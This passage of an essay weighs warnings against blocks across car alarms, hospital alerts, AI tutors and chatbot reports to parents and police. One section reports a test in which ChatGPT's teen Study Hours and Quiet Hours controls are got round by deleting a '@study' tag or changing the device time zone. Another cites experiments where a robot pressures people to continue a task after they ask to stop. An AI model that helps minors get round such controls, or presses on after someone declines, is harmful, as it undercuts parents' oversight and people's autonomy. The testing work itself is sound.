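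Finally, the driver needs something he can do, and time to do it. People almost always take time to act after receiving an alert, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018). They spend part of that time looking for confirmation. A driver can't consult his neighbours, but a navigation system can shorten the delay by finding a safe place to stop and rerouting him there.

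### How many alarms are true

The hardest of these steps to fix by better wording is belief, because most alarms about rare dangers are false. Let p be the share of situations that are dangerous (the base rate), d the share of dangerous situations that set off the alarm, and f the share of safe situations that set it off by mistake. True alarms then make up p × d of all situations, and false alarms make up (1 − p) × f. So

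share of alarms that are true = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 situations is dangerous, and that an alarm goes off in 95% of dangerous situations and 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 situations, the 100 dangerous ones produce 95 true alarms, and the 99,900 safe ones produce 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are true.

The table shows what happens when a designer changes the figures.

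| Dangerous situations | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 100,000 situations | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 5,095 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 1,094 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 0.1% | 180 | 44% |
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 50% |

Perfect detection hardly helps, because nearly all the alarms come from safe situations. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but a detector that requires stronger evidence usually misses more real dangers. The detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate misses 20 dangers in 100,000 situations instead of five. Another option, shown in the last row, is to use the alarm only where danger is more common, such as on long drives at night.

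### Alert fatigue

False alarms cause alert fatigue partly through habit, because the more often people get a warning, the less likely they are to notice it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians come to override alerts automatically and so miss the ones that could prevent harm.

People also learn from experience when a warning is unreliable. A driver who has stopped for fifty alarms without once feeling sleepy knows that the alarm is usually wrong, but whether he should ignore it depends on the stakes. If one alarm in 54 is true, and stopping always prevents the harm, he should stop whenever the harm is more than 54 times as bad as the inconvenience of stopping. A fatal crash is far worse than 54 stops, so he should still stop. A doctor who gets equally unreliable alerts about a mild side effect may be right to dismiss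 them.

Because of alert fatigue, an extra alarm can make people less safe overall, even if it detects real dangers. Suppose that a car's only alarm detects 95 dangers a year across a fleet, and drivers heed 60% of its warnings, which prevents 57 accidents. The manufacturer adds another alarm, which detects ten more dangers but goes off constantly. If drivers can't tell the two alarms apart and now heed only half of all warnings, the car detects 105 dangers but prevents just 52 or 53 accidents. The new alarm is worth adding only if drivers still heed more than about 54% of all warnings.

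The figures are invented, but the calculation explains why designers should consider how much each new warning would weaken the existing ones. Changing a warning's appearance can slow habituation. In one study that Wogalter and colleagues cite, people learned more about the hazards of alcohol from rotating warning labels than from a single label. But rotation doesn't reduce false alarms, and a driver will eventually learn that the alarms are usually wrong, however they are worded.

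### How often people override warnings

Hospital prescribing software provides some of the best evidence of alert fatigue. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. But an override doesn't always mean that the doctor ignored the warning. In 33% of cases, the doctor said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27% they said they would adjust the dose. Some doctors may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest, but if even half of them meant it, the alerts changed care much more often than the override rate suggests.

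Such high rates aren't inevitable. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, which also covers Saudi Arabia, reports that doctors overrode 22% of alerts in emergency care, 26% for inpatients and 29% for outpatients, in a sample of 46,212 medication alerts. The most common alerts in that sample concerned excessive single doses and severe interactions, which doctors probably thought were worth reading about.

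Alerts can also target patients at particular risk. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall, 60% when the patient had already taken a painkiller of this type and 4% when the patient hadn't. They apparently took earlier use as evidence that the drug was safe for that patient. If so, the alert failed at the relevance step, and a line explaining why past tolerance is or isn't reassuring might help more than a brighter colour.

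Alerts can be useful even when doctors dismiss many of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. Fewer studies measured patient outcomes, but most of those also reported a benefit.

People ignore some types of browser warning far more often than others. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, but only 23% of warnings about malicious software. The figures for Firefox were 33% and 7%. Certificate warnings often come from badly configured sites rather than attackers, so users had seen many false ones.

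Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, giving the safe choice a prominent button and making the option to proceed harder to find. The share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, but the redesign largely failed to improve their understanding of the threat. People can see this nudge and get round it, but it leaves them no better at judging the next warning. Browsers have changed a great deal since these studies, so the figures are better evidence about the effects of design than about how people behave now.

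### Robots that tell strangers what to do

A robot in a public place has to persuade people who never agreed to hear from it. In *Autonomous Social Distancing in Urban Environments using a Quadruped Robot* (2020), Fan, Chen and colleagues sent a dog-like robot around a university campus and a park during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the robot detected a crowd, it approached to about five metres away and played a recording that asked people to keep their distance. About half the people it approached followed the advice.

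That figure is weak evidence, since Fan and colleagues didn't report how many people were involved and had no comparison group to account for groups that would have broken up anyway. The explanations people gave are more useful. Most of those who ignored the robot said the pandemic wasn't severe enough to make distancing necessary, and the city had no known cases at the time. They had noticed and understood the message but saw no danger to themselves. Some others found the robot unfriendly and wanted to get away from it.

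*Stop Ignoring Me!* (Schneider, Liu et al., 2022) describes a robot that asked people in a shopping mall to stop using their phones while walking. About half of the 160 people it approached ignored it. Interviews with 19 people suggested that those who ignored the robot justified this by treating the matter as trivial. The researchers then changed the robot's approach to anticipate that response, and significantly fewer of the next 167 people ignored the robot. The two rounds ran one after the other, so differences between the crowds may explain some of the improvement.

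How a robot approaches people can matter as much as what it says. For the experiment first reported in *Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians* (2019), researchers observed an experienced security guard dealing with people who pretended either to be lost or to smoke where it was forbidden. He approached the smokers differently without being aware of it. He walked faster, at 1.3 metres per second instead of 1.1, and tended to turn sharply at the last moment so that he appeared in front of them, then kept pace with them.

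*Study on Design of Robot-Induced Social Interactions* (Mizumaru, 2023) describes a robot that approached people using phones in a shopping mall, told them that this was dangerous and asked them to stop. It always used the same words, but it copied either the way a guard confronts a smoker or a friendly approach. Of the 13 people it approached like a guard, 8 stopped, compared with 2 of the 11 it approached in a friendly way. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and might not have been if one person had behaved differently.

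The guard-like approach may also have worked partly because the robot got in people's way. One person heard the warning, steered around the robot and kept using the phone until the robot cut in front. This was a small amount of enforcement, because it made the warning harder to ignore. The guard estimated that 80% of people obey him, and one person who had ignored the robot stopped using the phone when a researcher walked up. A human may therefore still have more influence than a robot. The next section covers experiments on robot authority that test this more closely.

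### Adding enforcement to cars

The best-known test of replacing a warning with a block involved seat belts. For the 1974 model year, US rules led carmakers to fit most new cars with an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. In 1975, Leon Robertson published roadside observations showing that belt use was about twice as high in these cars as in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. But many drivers disconnected the interlock or kept the belt fastened behind them. A heavy shopping bag on the passenger seat could also stop a car from starting.

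The public hated seat-belt interlocks, which kept a car from starting until the front seat belts were fastened. In October 1974, Congress prohibited the safety regulator from requiring interlocks or any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds, so anger at the interlocks weakened the buzzer too. Congress lifted the eight-second limit in 2012 but kept the ban on requiring interlocks.

In the meantime, carmakers could still install longer reminders. Ford introduced one in model year 2000 that chimed on and off for several minutes. An early comparison found that 76% of drivers with this reminder wore belts, against 71% in Fords without it. In 2019, David Kidd and Jeremiah Singer published a small experiment with drivers who didn't always wear a belt. A persistent reminder increased belt use by about a third compared with a brief, intermittent one, and so did an interlock that limited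 the car's speed. Stronger reminders may therefore achieve much of what enforcement does. In January 2025, the US regulator adopted a rule that calls for front-seat warnings to continue until people fasten their belts.

A chime that continues until the driver fastens the belt is nagging, and it would fail the earlier test because the driver can't end it by saying no. The case for allowing it in a car is that the law already requires most drivers to wear a belt, and the chime is nearly always right about whether the belt is fastened. The legal argument doesn't apply to the woman with the dispenser, because she has no legal duty to take her tablet.

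Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which is something between a warning and a block. It uses cameras, maps or both to work out the speed limit. If the driver exceeds the limit, the car may sound an alarm, vibrate, push back against the driver's foot or reduce engine power. The driver can override the system by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch it off until the next time the car starts.

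The European Transport Safety Council has predicted that widespread use of intelligent speed assistance will reduce road deaths by 20%, but this depends on drivers leaving the system on. In a British trial in the 2000s, young drivers, men and people who intended to speed were the most likely to override it, so it had the least effect on the drivers who most needed it. A system that was harder to override would do more to slow these drivers, but it would also act on all of its own mistakes. For example, if its camera read a 30 sign on a side road, it could slow a car sharply in fast traffic.

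### When to block instead of warn

A block improves on a warning only when it stops people who would have ignored the warning. Let q be the share of alarms that are true, r the share of true warnings that people heed, H the harm from the danger, and B the cost of blocking someone who was safe. If the block always works, it is better than the warning when

q × (1 − r) × H > (1 − q) × B

If people heed half of true warnings and an alarm is right 1.9% of the time, blocking is better than warning only when the harm is at least 105 times as bad as a mistaken block. If the alarm is right half the time, the harm only has to be more than twice as bad.

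*Planning for the Unexpected and Unintended Effects of mHealth Interventions* describes a trial by B. Strom and colleagues as a case of unintended harm. The trial tested an alert that came close to stopping doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a certain antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the comparison group. This was a great success by the usual measure, but the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

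Some blocks avoid this problem because the person with the relevant knowledge sets them up in advance. *“Antibiotic hardstop” on electronic prescribing* (Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues, 2022) describes a function that makes doctors review antibiotic prescriptions by ending each order at a time the prescriber chooses, five days by default. A website's owner can similarly have browsers refuse any connection with a faulty certificate, with no option to continue. The owner has committed to keeping the certificate valid, so a fault is more likely to mean an attack.

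These cases suggest conditions for using a block:

- The system can detect the danger reliably enough that mistaken blocks are rare.
- The harm is severe, and could happen before the person reconsiders or anyone else steps in.
- Many people ignore the warning, even after designers have improved it.
- The danger threatens other people, or the person agreed to the block beforehand.
- Blocking is itself safe, and there is a quick way round it in an emergency.

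Alcohol interlocks for convicted drunk drivers meet most of these conditions. They test the driver's breath before the car will start, drunk driving endangers everyone on the road, and people convicted of it are relatively likely to do it again. A 2011 review by Elder and colleagues found that interlocks reduced re-arrests by about two-thirds while they were installed. The benefit disappeared once they were removed, so the interlocks had restrained the drivers without changing their habits.

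The drowsiness alarm meets fewer of the conditions. Most of its warnings are false, and stopping a car in a motorway lane could cause the crash it was meant to prevent. The system should warn the driver, help him find somewhere to stop and, if he doesn't respond at all, slow the car gradually and pull over where it is safe. A driver who has lost consciousness hasn't chosen to ignore the warning, so taking over doesn't override his decision.

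The main moral objection to blocking is that adults are entitled to take risks with their own lives. This objection is strongest when the risk falls almost entirely on the person, as with the blood-pressure tablet, and much weaker when a driver endangers others. Defenders of seat-belt interlocks can reply that an unbelted passenger may injure others in the car, and that everyone shares the cost of treating injuries. The argument about cost is too broad, because it would also justify blocking people from climbing mountains or eating badly.

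Blocks also have practical drawbacks. People find ways round them, as they did in 1974, and those who get used to a block may stop checking for danger themselves. Companies could also use a block for something other than its original purpose. Some US car lenders already use devices that prevent a car from starting when the borrower misses a payment, and a safety interlock with a remote connection could do the same. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by specifying which dangers may trigger a block and requiring the emergency override to work without the manufacturer's permission.

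## Classrooms and tutoring: authority borrowed from teachers

Teaching has no equivalent of the interlock that keeps a drunk driver off the road, because no device can make a pupil think. Suppose a 13-year-old boy has ten equations to solve, and a tutoring program is responsible for his learning how. The program can explain the method, choose problems at the right level and spot his mistakes, but he can ignore it, keep asking it for the answers or open another window. Compliance also achieves less here than in medicine, because a tablet works even if the patient takes it grudgingly, while copying an answer teaches the boy almost nothing.

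A teacher can keep a pupil in at break or ring his parents, and the pupil already expects teachers to tell him what to do. A tutoring program has that kind of authority only if a teacher or school lends it.

### How pupils get out of Study mode

ChatGPT's Study mode is a tutoring feature that gives hints and asks questions instead of giving solutions. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds that makes more use of it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes homework reminders, which steer pupils towards Study mode when they want a shortcut, and Study Hours, when Study mode is on by default. Either the teenager or a parent can set the hours.

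The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports how easily a pupil can avoid all this. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US group that advocates for children's online safety. Its testers set up accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and asked ChatGPT 40 times on each account to complete either a set of problems on Pythagoras's theorem or a history writing task.

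With Study mode on, a pop-up with the option "Show me the answer" appeared in 43% of responses to the younger account and 90% of responses to the older one. Testers who chose that option could usually get the finished assignment, while those who didn't typically got tutoring. Pupils can also get around Study Hours, which puts "@study" in front of each message. Deleting it once in a chat returns them to ordinary ChatGPT, which completed every assignment in testing.

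The reminders were little more effective. With Study mode off, a reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments. It had completed about 80% of them before the launch, although the underlying model may also have changed in between.

OpenAI doesn't dispute that pupils can leave Study Hours, and says the exit is intentional (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026). It had consulted education experts and teenagers, and chose a flexible arrangement over a hard parental lock. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, tells parents that Study Hours don't block access. The company does dispute other findings, mainly about alerts to parents, which the next section covers. Common Sense Media receives some of its funding from OpenAI (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026), but that would probably soften its criticism.

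Letting pupils leave Study Hours can be useful, since a pupil who is stuck on the last problem at ten at night may learn more from a worked answer than from a sixth hint. But a parent who sets Study Hours could easily think the setting is enforced. OpenAI does enforce another parental setting, Quiet Hours, by shutting down the app, and the testers got round it only by changing the device's time zone.

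A lock on Study mode would still do limited good at home, because the boy could open a different chatbot, but in a classroom a teacher can see his screen.

### Whether pupils use AI tutors, and whether they learn

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025, is the best-known study of guardrails. Nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey practised maths, some with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and some with a tutor version that gave teacher-prepared hints and withheld answers. Practice scores rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and by 127% with the tutor. On a later exam taken without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

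The guardrails therefore prevented the harm but produced no clear gain. The practice scores were badly misleading, which matters to any school that judges or pays for a tutor based on the work pupils hand in.

Developers can make an AI tutor better at withholding answers. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes how Khan Academy, a large provider of online lessons, changed the instructions behind its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor then gave away the final answer 85.5% less often, though such changes make no difference to pupils who never talk to the tutor.

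*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year test of the AI tutor Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. The researchers randomly chose which grades would spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their mix of teaching and practice software, which had no AI tutor.

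In the second year, 96% of the pupils whose messages the researchers analysed tried Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Few of the messages contained any mathematical thinking. The examples below are lightly paraphrased.

| What the pupil sent | Share of messages | Example |
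|---|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal effort, including requests for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Something unrelated | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

Khanmigo asks questions that invite bare answers, so a pupil who gives one isn't necessarily being lazy. Even so, pupils asked or explained something in only about one message in seven.

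The programme raised maths scores by roughly 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, a small gain. Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor appears to produce about as much learning per hour. Among pupils with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week made more progress. Once the researchers accounted for skills mastered, chatting more was not associated with more progress. The comparison gives no sign that the chats helped, though it can't rule that out, because pupils chose how much to chat.

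The school could require practice, and each pupil did about half an hour a week. Nobody required pupils to discuss their mistakes with Khanmigo, the AI tutor, and mostly they didn't. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to the tutor.

Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, has compared AI tutoring to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for pupils to ask for help. "Some will; most won't," he says in the Star-Telegram's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor, which Khan describes in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* as part of the practice problems and no longer an add-on.

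Use was lower still for an AI reading tutor in two other US school districts. According to the LA School Report, pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) explains that the researchers randomly gave some of these pupils a trained helper, either a staff member or an older pupil who read well. Oreopoulos and Low note in their review of earlier work that the helpers increased use but not achievement.

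Other trials have had better results:

- In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils who revised science with an AI tutor averaged 13.95 marks, compared with 11.39 for pupils who revised as usual, a gain of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31% of the 929 pupils who started didn't take the final test, and the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group.
- *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested an AI maths tutor in British secondary schools. The platform opened a chat when a wrong answer revealed a misconception, and a human tutor checked each message that the AI drafted. These pupils were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a problem on the next topic than pupils whose human tutor worked alone.
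- *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students. They did better in supervised exams when their own instructors had designed the AI tools they used.

People had a large part in the last two trials, as supervisors or designers, but neither trial tested whether this caused the gains. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the platform in the British maths trial presented the tutor to pupils as human, which other schools shouldn't copy. A person approved every message, but pupils who might have worked harder for a human didn't know how much of the tutoring came from a machine.

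### Which kinds of power a machine can have

In 1959, the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven described five bases of power, or reasons why one person can influence another. Raven later added a sixth, information.

| Basis of power | A teacher has it when | Could a tutoring program have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Pupils want the marks or free time she can give | Yes, if the school lets it award something they want |
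| Coercive | Pupils expect her to punish them | Only if the school gives it control of a penalty |
| Legitimate | Pupils accept that she has a right to direct them | Only on loan from a teacher or school |
| Referent | Pupils admire her and want her approval | Partly, although its approval is only simulated |
| Expert | Pupils believe she knows more than they do | Yes |
| Informational | Her reasons convince them | Yes |

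A tutoring program's strongest basis of power is expertise, but the surer the boy is that the program knows the answer, the more sense it makes for him to ask for it rather than work it out. Referent power might get him to work harder, but a tutor that acts hurt when he gives up would be using the feigned sadness that the earlier tests ruled out. Information avoids both problems, but even a convincing explanation of why algebra matters may not keep him off his phone.

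That leaves reward, coercion and legitimacy, which all depend on a school's decision. Even a program's gold stars matter little to the boy unless somebody he cares about notices them.

### Experiments with robots in charge

People don't always accept a machine in a role that would give a person authority. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a humanoid robot try to persuade adults to change their answers in attention and memory tasks. According to an article by University of Toronto Engineering, some of the 32 volunteers dealt only with the robot, which acted as the experimenter. For the others, a man was the experimenter and introduced the robot as a helper. Everyone did the tasks twice, once earning money for correct answers and once losing money for wrong ones.

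The robot was more persuasive as a helper than as the experimenter, and more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it imposed penalties. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have seen it as a legitimate authority, or may have found it domineering or a threat to their independence.

The helper's advantage may have come from borrowed authority, because volunteers who met the robot as a "peer" had also met a human experimenter who vouched for it. The result on penalties may also have a cause other than a dislike of punishment. Prospect theory holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and gamble when they stand to lose. Saunderson and Nejat think participants may have seen the robot's suggestion as the safer choice, which would make it more attractive when there was money to win.

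Experiments at the University of Manitoba tested whether people would obey a robot. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) found that people obeyed a robot experimenter less than a human one, but the robot could still pressure them to continue with a very tedious task. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reported later experiments in which about half of participants carried on for a robot even after saying they wanted to stop. The type of robot and how autonomous it seemed made no detectable difference.

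These findings are compatible with the Toronto ones because a robot can keep someone at a dull job without being able to change their mind about an answer. Chang and colleagues also note that in earlier studies a human researcher generally had to introduce the robot as an experimenter or coach, so its authority came from outside the robot. A school might find the Manitoba results more worrying than encouraging, since a tutor that keeps going after a child has asked to stop isn't obviously a good one.

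In their own video experiment, described earlier, they tried to give a robot authority through its behaviour alone. The videos were set in a museum, and participants decided whether they would agree to four requests, such as filling in a questionnaire or donating 1,000 yen. On average, they agreed to 3.53 requests with the livelier robot and 3.42 with the plainer one. Perceived authority was 3.87 for the livelier robot and 4.09 for the plainer one.

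The difference in compliance is tiny and barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The paper's counts for individual requests imply slightly higher averages, of 3.66 and 3.54. Nobody had to hand over money, and most participants said they decided based on whether a request was reasonable and easy. Several said the robot had authority because it represented the museum. Across the experiment, people who felt more authority did comply more, so the livelier robot probably succeeded through its conversation, despite seeming less official.

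The authority to punish seems to be the hardest kind for a machine to acquire. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) reviews research on obedience to robots and describes the results on authority as mixed. In one experiment, people complied more with a robot that seemed to have greater authority than the human experimenter. In another, by Jois and Wagner, people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered, and may not have accepted its authority to punish at all.

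### From adults in a laboratory to pupils in a school

All of these participants had volunteered, and most met the robot once, whereas pupils have to attend school and would work with a tutor for months. Some of Chang and colleagues' participants complied because they were curious about what the robot would do next, and that curiosity wouldn't last through months of tutoring.

Children may also be more deferential than adults. In an experiment that Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues published in 2018, three small robots gave obviously wrong answers to a simple visual question. Children aged seven to nine often went along with them, while adults didn't. But the children mentioned earlier abused robots that were making requests. A child may trust a machine's answers without feeling obliged to do as it asks.

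The bigger problem is that these experiments measured compliance, and a pupil can comply without learning. If the boy types numbers until the program lets him go, he has obeyed it. So the experiments better predict whether pupils will stay at their desks than whether they will understand equations.

### Three ways to arrange authority

The simplest arrangement is for the tutor to act alone. It explains, encourages and offers help, and it lets the boy leave when he wants to. This suits pupils who already want to learn, and it works at home and late at night, when no teacher is available. But the usage figures suggest that many struggling pupils would get very little from it. A company that sells such a tutor can reasonably accept a duty of effort, but it has no way to fulfil a duty of result.

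The tutoring program can also report to a teacher, who decides what to do. The teacher might insist that the boy finish, but she might also discover that he can't read the question or that he was awake all night. She has legitimate authority over him and can find out more than the program can.

Reports must also be accurate enough to act on. Suppose five pupils in a class of 30 have given up. The program correctly flags four of them, but it also flags five of the other 25 because they are sitting still while they think. The teacher gets nine reports, of which five are wrong. She can use them to decide whose desk to visit first, but punishing pupils based on them would be unfair.

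To produce those reports, the program has to watch the pupils. In *Should We Welcome Robot Teachers?* (2016), the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey argues that classroom robots threaten children's privacy, especially when they pose as friends, use sensors to measure children's responses or keep records. Monitoring can also hinder learning. Pupils can ask a machine tutor questions they would be embarrassed to ask in class, but they may stop if they think their teacher will read those questions.

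A school can reduce this drawback by having the program report how many problems a pupil has tried and where he is stuck, without passing on what he wrote. The school should tell pupils about the reports at the start and let them see their own. Similarly, OpenAI lets a parent with a linked account set Study Hours but not read the child's conversations.

The school could also let the tutor impose sanctions itself, such as taking away break time or lowering a mark. Sharkey opposes this kind of authority. She questions whether robots can control children or make decisions about their behaviour, and asks who would be accountable if they did. She concludes that there are good reasons not to welcome robots as fully fledged teachers.

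Her objection about ability is weaker than it was in 2016, because current models interpret conversation far better than the classroom robots of that time. A defender of sanctions could add that teachers have favourites and bad days. But a fair punishment depends on why the boy stopped working, which the program often can't tell from his typing. More capable software also doesn't solve the problem of legitimacy, because if he thinks a punishment is unjust, he needs to be able to argue with someone who can withdraw it. The experiments also give schools a practical reason for caution, because a tutor that punishes pupils may persuade them less.

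### Structure that pupils can't switch off

A tutor can have firm rules without the power to punish. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a 2026 experiment with NUMI, a maths platform, in the same Tennessee district as the Khanmigo trial. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school pupils to practise with or without AI help, and with or without a rule that they had to master each step before moving on. Chalkbeat reports that the AI tutor appeared without pupils having to ask.

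Pupils with the AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they answered more accurately, especially right after a mistake. A week later, without AI, they were slightly more likely to answer similar questions correctly. The experiment was short, but it suggests that it may be useful to offer help when pupils need it, as NUMI did, instead of waiting for them to ask, as Khanmigo did.

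Requiring a correct answer before the next question is a form of blocking, which gives the program a small amount of enforcement power. This is easier to defend than a sanction because the teacher chooses the rule in advance, it applies to every pupil in the same way, and it doesn't depend on how the program rates anyone's attitude. Children also have less claim than adults to decide how they work, since the law already requires them to attend school and teachers decide what they do there. A pupil who wants to become good at maths may still avoid the work on a given day, and the rule helps prevent that.

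Such rules are hardest to defend when a pupil is really stuck, because a tutor that withholds the answer indefinitely would keep him stuck, and he might start guessing just to escape. So the program should show a worked solution or call the teacher over after a few honest attempts, and the teacher should be able to switch the rule off for a particular child. Schools don't yet know how much conversation with an AI tutor adds to a worked solution. *AI Tutoring After Mistakes*, a trial registration, describes a year-long study planned for 2027–28 in which pupils who answer wrongly will get either an AI tutor or a worked solution, under identical mastery rules.

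Age also matters. A 17-year-old will soon be studying with nobody to set the rules, so he needs practice at choosing not to ask for the answer. A school could let older pupils turn off the tutoring mode for homework but keep supervised tests without AI. Pupils who always ask for the answer would then find out what they haven't learned while a teacher can still help.

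## When to alert parents, police or regulators

A false report can do more harm when it goes to the police than when it goes to a teacher. If a tutoring program wrongly reports that a pupil is stuck, his teacher walks over and finds him thinking, but armed police may come to a user's door if a chatbot company wrongly reports that he is planning a shooting.

The woman with the dispenser knew from the first day that it would report missed doses, and the nurse who received the reports could do little more than phone her. But a parent can take away a phone or keep a teenager at home, and police can search a house or detain someone. A company that can prompt a police visit therefore has some indirect enforcement power. Its users may not have meaningfully agreed to this, since clicking "accept" on terms of service falls far short of the informed consent that Hooker and Kim wanted for reports that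 lead to penalties.

In the notification threshold, the harm that reporting itself does (c) is larger, because one frightening mistake can make a person unwilling to ask anyone for help. Reporting can even make harm more likely, in which case its protective effect (e) is negative. For example, if a girl's father beats her, telling him that she is suicidal may put her in more danger.

### The therapist's duty to protect

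Therapists have worked for 50 years under a rule about when to alert others. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have found out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

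Her parents sued. In 1976, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if he determines, or by the standards of his profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else, and a therapist who takes it has met his duty even if the victim is still harmed.

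The duty has three main conditions:

- **A special relationship.** The law doesn't generally require people to control a dangerous person or warn those he might hurt. The court made an exception because the therapist had taken Poddar on as a patient.
- **A serious threat.** Under a California law of 1985, therapists are liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient told them of a serious threat of physical violence.
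- **An identifiable victim.** In 1980, the same court rejected a claim against a county that had released a young offender who said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. He did so within a day, but he had never indicated which child.

Some US states allow therapists to warn people but don't require it. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist disclose a danger facing a group of people rather than one person. The court considered how clear, serious and imminent the danger was.

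The Tarasoff duty doesn't cover suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court declined to extend it to a psychiatrist who hadn't told a couple that their daughter might kill herself. Alerts about self-harm therefore need a different justification. For a child, the obvious one is that parents are responsible for her safety and can't protect her from a danger they don't know about.

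### Which conditions a chatbot company meets

The special relationship is the most doubtful. A therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, and a court can compare the therapist's judgement with what other therapists would have concluded. A chatbot company has a contract with each user but does not examine them, and no established profession sets a standard for predicting violence from chats.

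On the other hand, these companies invite people to confide in their products, scan the conversations for danger and can ban users. The case for a duty becomes much stronger once an employee has read a user's messages and discussed whether to call the police, because a person has then recognised a possible threat. Courts have not yet settled whether that is enough to create a duty. A later section covers the lawsuits.

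A company can sometimes meet the other two conditions. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida case in which Anthropic alerted the police to a user who had allegedly threatened a shooting at a sheriff's office, and deputies went to her home and arrested her. The staff of a sheriff's office are an identifiable group, and the alleged threat was of serious violence.

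It is harder to tell from text than in person whether somebody means what they say. According to the arrest report described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic's automated systems flagged a woman's chat with Claude, and a person reviewed it before police became involved. The headline compares her use of Claude to keeping a diary, and people write in diaries about things they would never do. A therapist could have asked her what she meant and watched her face as she answered.

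### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI's parental notifications are a working example of an alert system. Combining OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* with the company's other accounts of its safety systems gives these steps:

1. A parent and a teenager link their accounts. Alerts are on by default, but OpenAI can't send any until a few hours after linking. Either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent hears about it if the teenager does.
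2. Automatic systems flag a conversation that may show a serious risk.
3. Specially trained reviewers read it and decide whether there is a serious concern about self-harm, or behaviour that may point to an eating disorder.
4. OpenAI contacts the linked parent by email, text message or push notification. Its target is to do so within an hour.
5. The parent learns what type of concern it is and where to find help, but doesn't see the conversation.

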